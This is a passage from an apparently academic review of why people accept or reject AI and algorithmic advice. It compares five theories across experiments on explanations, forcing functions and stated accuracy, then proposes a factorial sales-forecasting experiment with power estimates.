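A biography's difficulty is 0 when everyone chooses the same profession and 1 when answers are spread evenly across the five professions. If 84% choose the same profession, the difficulty is 0.2, and if 52% do, it is 0.6. A biography counts as easy when most people agree on the answer, even if that answer is wrong. The difficulty of the 14 biographies ranged from 0.1 to 0.66.

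In the main experiment, 200 people classified biographies with the AI's help, and about half of them also saw which words had influenced its answer. On easy biographies, people who saw these explanations agreed with the AI's mistakes less often. This advantage disappeared as the decisions became harder, and on the hardest ones agreement was slightly higher with explanations. The effect of explanations varied significantly with difficulty for agreement (p = 0.039), but not for accuracy (p = 0.118).

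Explanations helped on hard mazes and on easy biographies. These results are compatible if explanations help when they make mistakes visible. A highlighted route that passes through a wall is visibly wrong in a maze of any size, and highlighting saves the most work in a large maze. Highlighted words in a biography show why the AI chose "surgeon", but they don't help a reader check that answer if the reader can't tell whether the person is a surgeon or a physician. For such cases, a theory that weighs the effort of checking must also account for the chance that checking won't settle the question.

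The experiment covers one task and 14 AI mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues caution against generalizing from it. They analyzed only cases where the AI was wrong, so explanations on easy biographies might have helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, or might have made them more reluctant to accept any advice. Every participant also saw 14 biographies that the AI classified correctly, and acceptance rates for those would help to distinguish these possibilities.

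### Expected accuracy

A simpler theory is that people use advice in proportion to how accurate they expect the adviser to be. Preferences for humans or algorithms would reflect guesses about accuracy, and would fade once people had better information. Cillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, using a sequential protocol with advice from human experts, algorithms, and algorithms with human oversight. They varied whether participants received explicit information about the source's accuracy.

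Information about accuracy increased the use of advice from all three sources, and participants used more accurate sources more, whatever the type of source. This agrees with Bailey and colleagues' finding that people move further towards advice from advisers who seem better. For each source, participants who thought it more accurate also used it more. This is weaker evidence, because people may decide a source is accurate after choosing to follow it.

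One result counts against the simplest form of the theory. Participants expected the combined systems to be more accurate than either algorithms or human experts, but did not use their advice more. The difference in expectations may have been too small to matter. If a participant's own typical error is 20 and the adviser's expected error falls from 10 to 9, the ideal weight on advice rises only from 0.80 to 0.83. If weights have a standard deviation of 0.3 across participants, an experiment would need nearly 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

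The aversion experiments are harder for the theory to explain. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants expected less of the model after seeing it perform, as the theory predicts, but most of them bet on the human even though they still rated the model as more accurate on average. Something besides expected accuracy must therefore affect people's choices, perhaps a wish to keep control or a dislike of errors they could have avoided.

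Expectations about an adviser also don't help people identify which of its recommendations are wrong. Telling people how accurate an AI is can therefore correct an overall tendency to give its advice too little or too much weight, without changing how well they distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

### The five theories and the same findings

The table compares the theories on four results that seem to conflict.

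| Theory | People gave identical advice more weight when it came from an algorithm | Fewer people chose a model after seeing it perform | Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice and of some right advice | Explanations helped on hard mazes but on easy biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and personal treatment | Fits if the algorithm seemed more capable | Fits if the model came to seem less capable than a person | No prediction | No prediction |
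| Constant weight | No prediction | No prediction | Fits if forcing lowers the weight | No prediction |
| Weak discrimination | A lower threshold, for reasons it leaves open | A higher threshold, for reasons it leaves open | A higher threshold and slightly better discrimination | Explanations improve discrimination only where people can use them |
| Cost of checking | No prediction | No prediction | Fits if forcing makes relying on the AI more effortful | Fits the mazes; needs an addition for the biographies |
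| Expected accuracy | Fits if people expected the algorithm to be more accurate | Fits only in part, because most people still thought the model better | No prediction | No prediction |

No theory explains all four columns on its own. Two theories concern people's opinion of the adviser and work best for the first two columns. The theory based on the effort of checking concerns individual recommendations and works better for the last two. The signal-detection model can describe all four columns, but it needs other theories to explain them.

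Some of the theories are also compatible. Expected accuracy could set a person's threshold for accepting advice, while the effort of checking determines how well they tell right advice from wrong. Giving all advice the same weight looks almost the same in yes-or-no decisions as being poor at telling right advice from wrong, since either way people follow both kinds about equally often. Pointing out the doubtful advice should be enough to help people who can't identify it themselves, but people who weight all advice equally out of habit will continue to do so.

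### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could adapt the shop example. Participants would forecast sales for 20 products, see an AI's forecast for each and revise their own. Ten products would be on promotion, but the AI's forecasts would not account for the promotions. The researchers would then compare how much weight participants gave the AI's forecasts for ordinary and promoted products. Ideally, participants would give them much less weight for promoted products.

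They would also vary four features at random and independently of one another:

- whether the numbers describe a product's sales or one described customer's purchases, a more personal task
- whether a note marks each forecast that left out a promotion
- whether an accurate forecast earns one cent or 50
- whether participants learn that the AI's typical error is small or large (two versions of the AI would make both statements true)

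| Change | Capability and personal treatment | Constant weight | Weak discrimination | Cost of checking | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More personal task | Weight falls | No change | No change | No change | No change, because stated accuracy is the same |
| Doubtful forecasts marked | No prediction | Gap stays near zero | Gap grows | Gap grows, because checking is easier | Gap grows if people expect marked forecasts to be worse |
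| Higher bonus | No prediction | Gap stays near zero | No change if people can't spot the doubtful forecasts | Gap grows even without marks | No change |
| AI described as more accurate | Weight rises, mainly for the impersonal task | Weight may rise equally for both kinds of product | Weight rises for both kinds | Weight rises and the gap shrinks, because checking pays less | Weight rises |

The second and third rows are the most informative. If marking the doubtful forecasts left the gap near zero, habit would be the likely cause. If marking them widened the gap but a higher bonus did not, people probably lacked the information to judge the forecasts. If the bonus alone widened the gap, people could already judge the forecasts but had not found it worth the effort.

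The four features make 16 combinations, so an experiment with 50 people in each would need 800 participants. Each feature would divide them into two groups of 400, which is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The prediction that stated accuracy matters mainly for impersonal tasks is harder to test, because testing it means comparing one difference with another. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about four times as many people.
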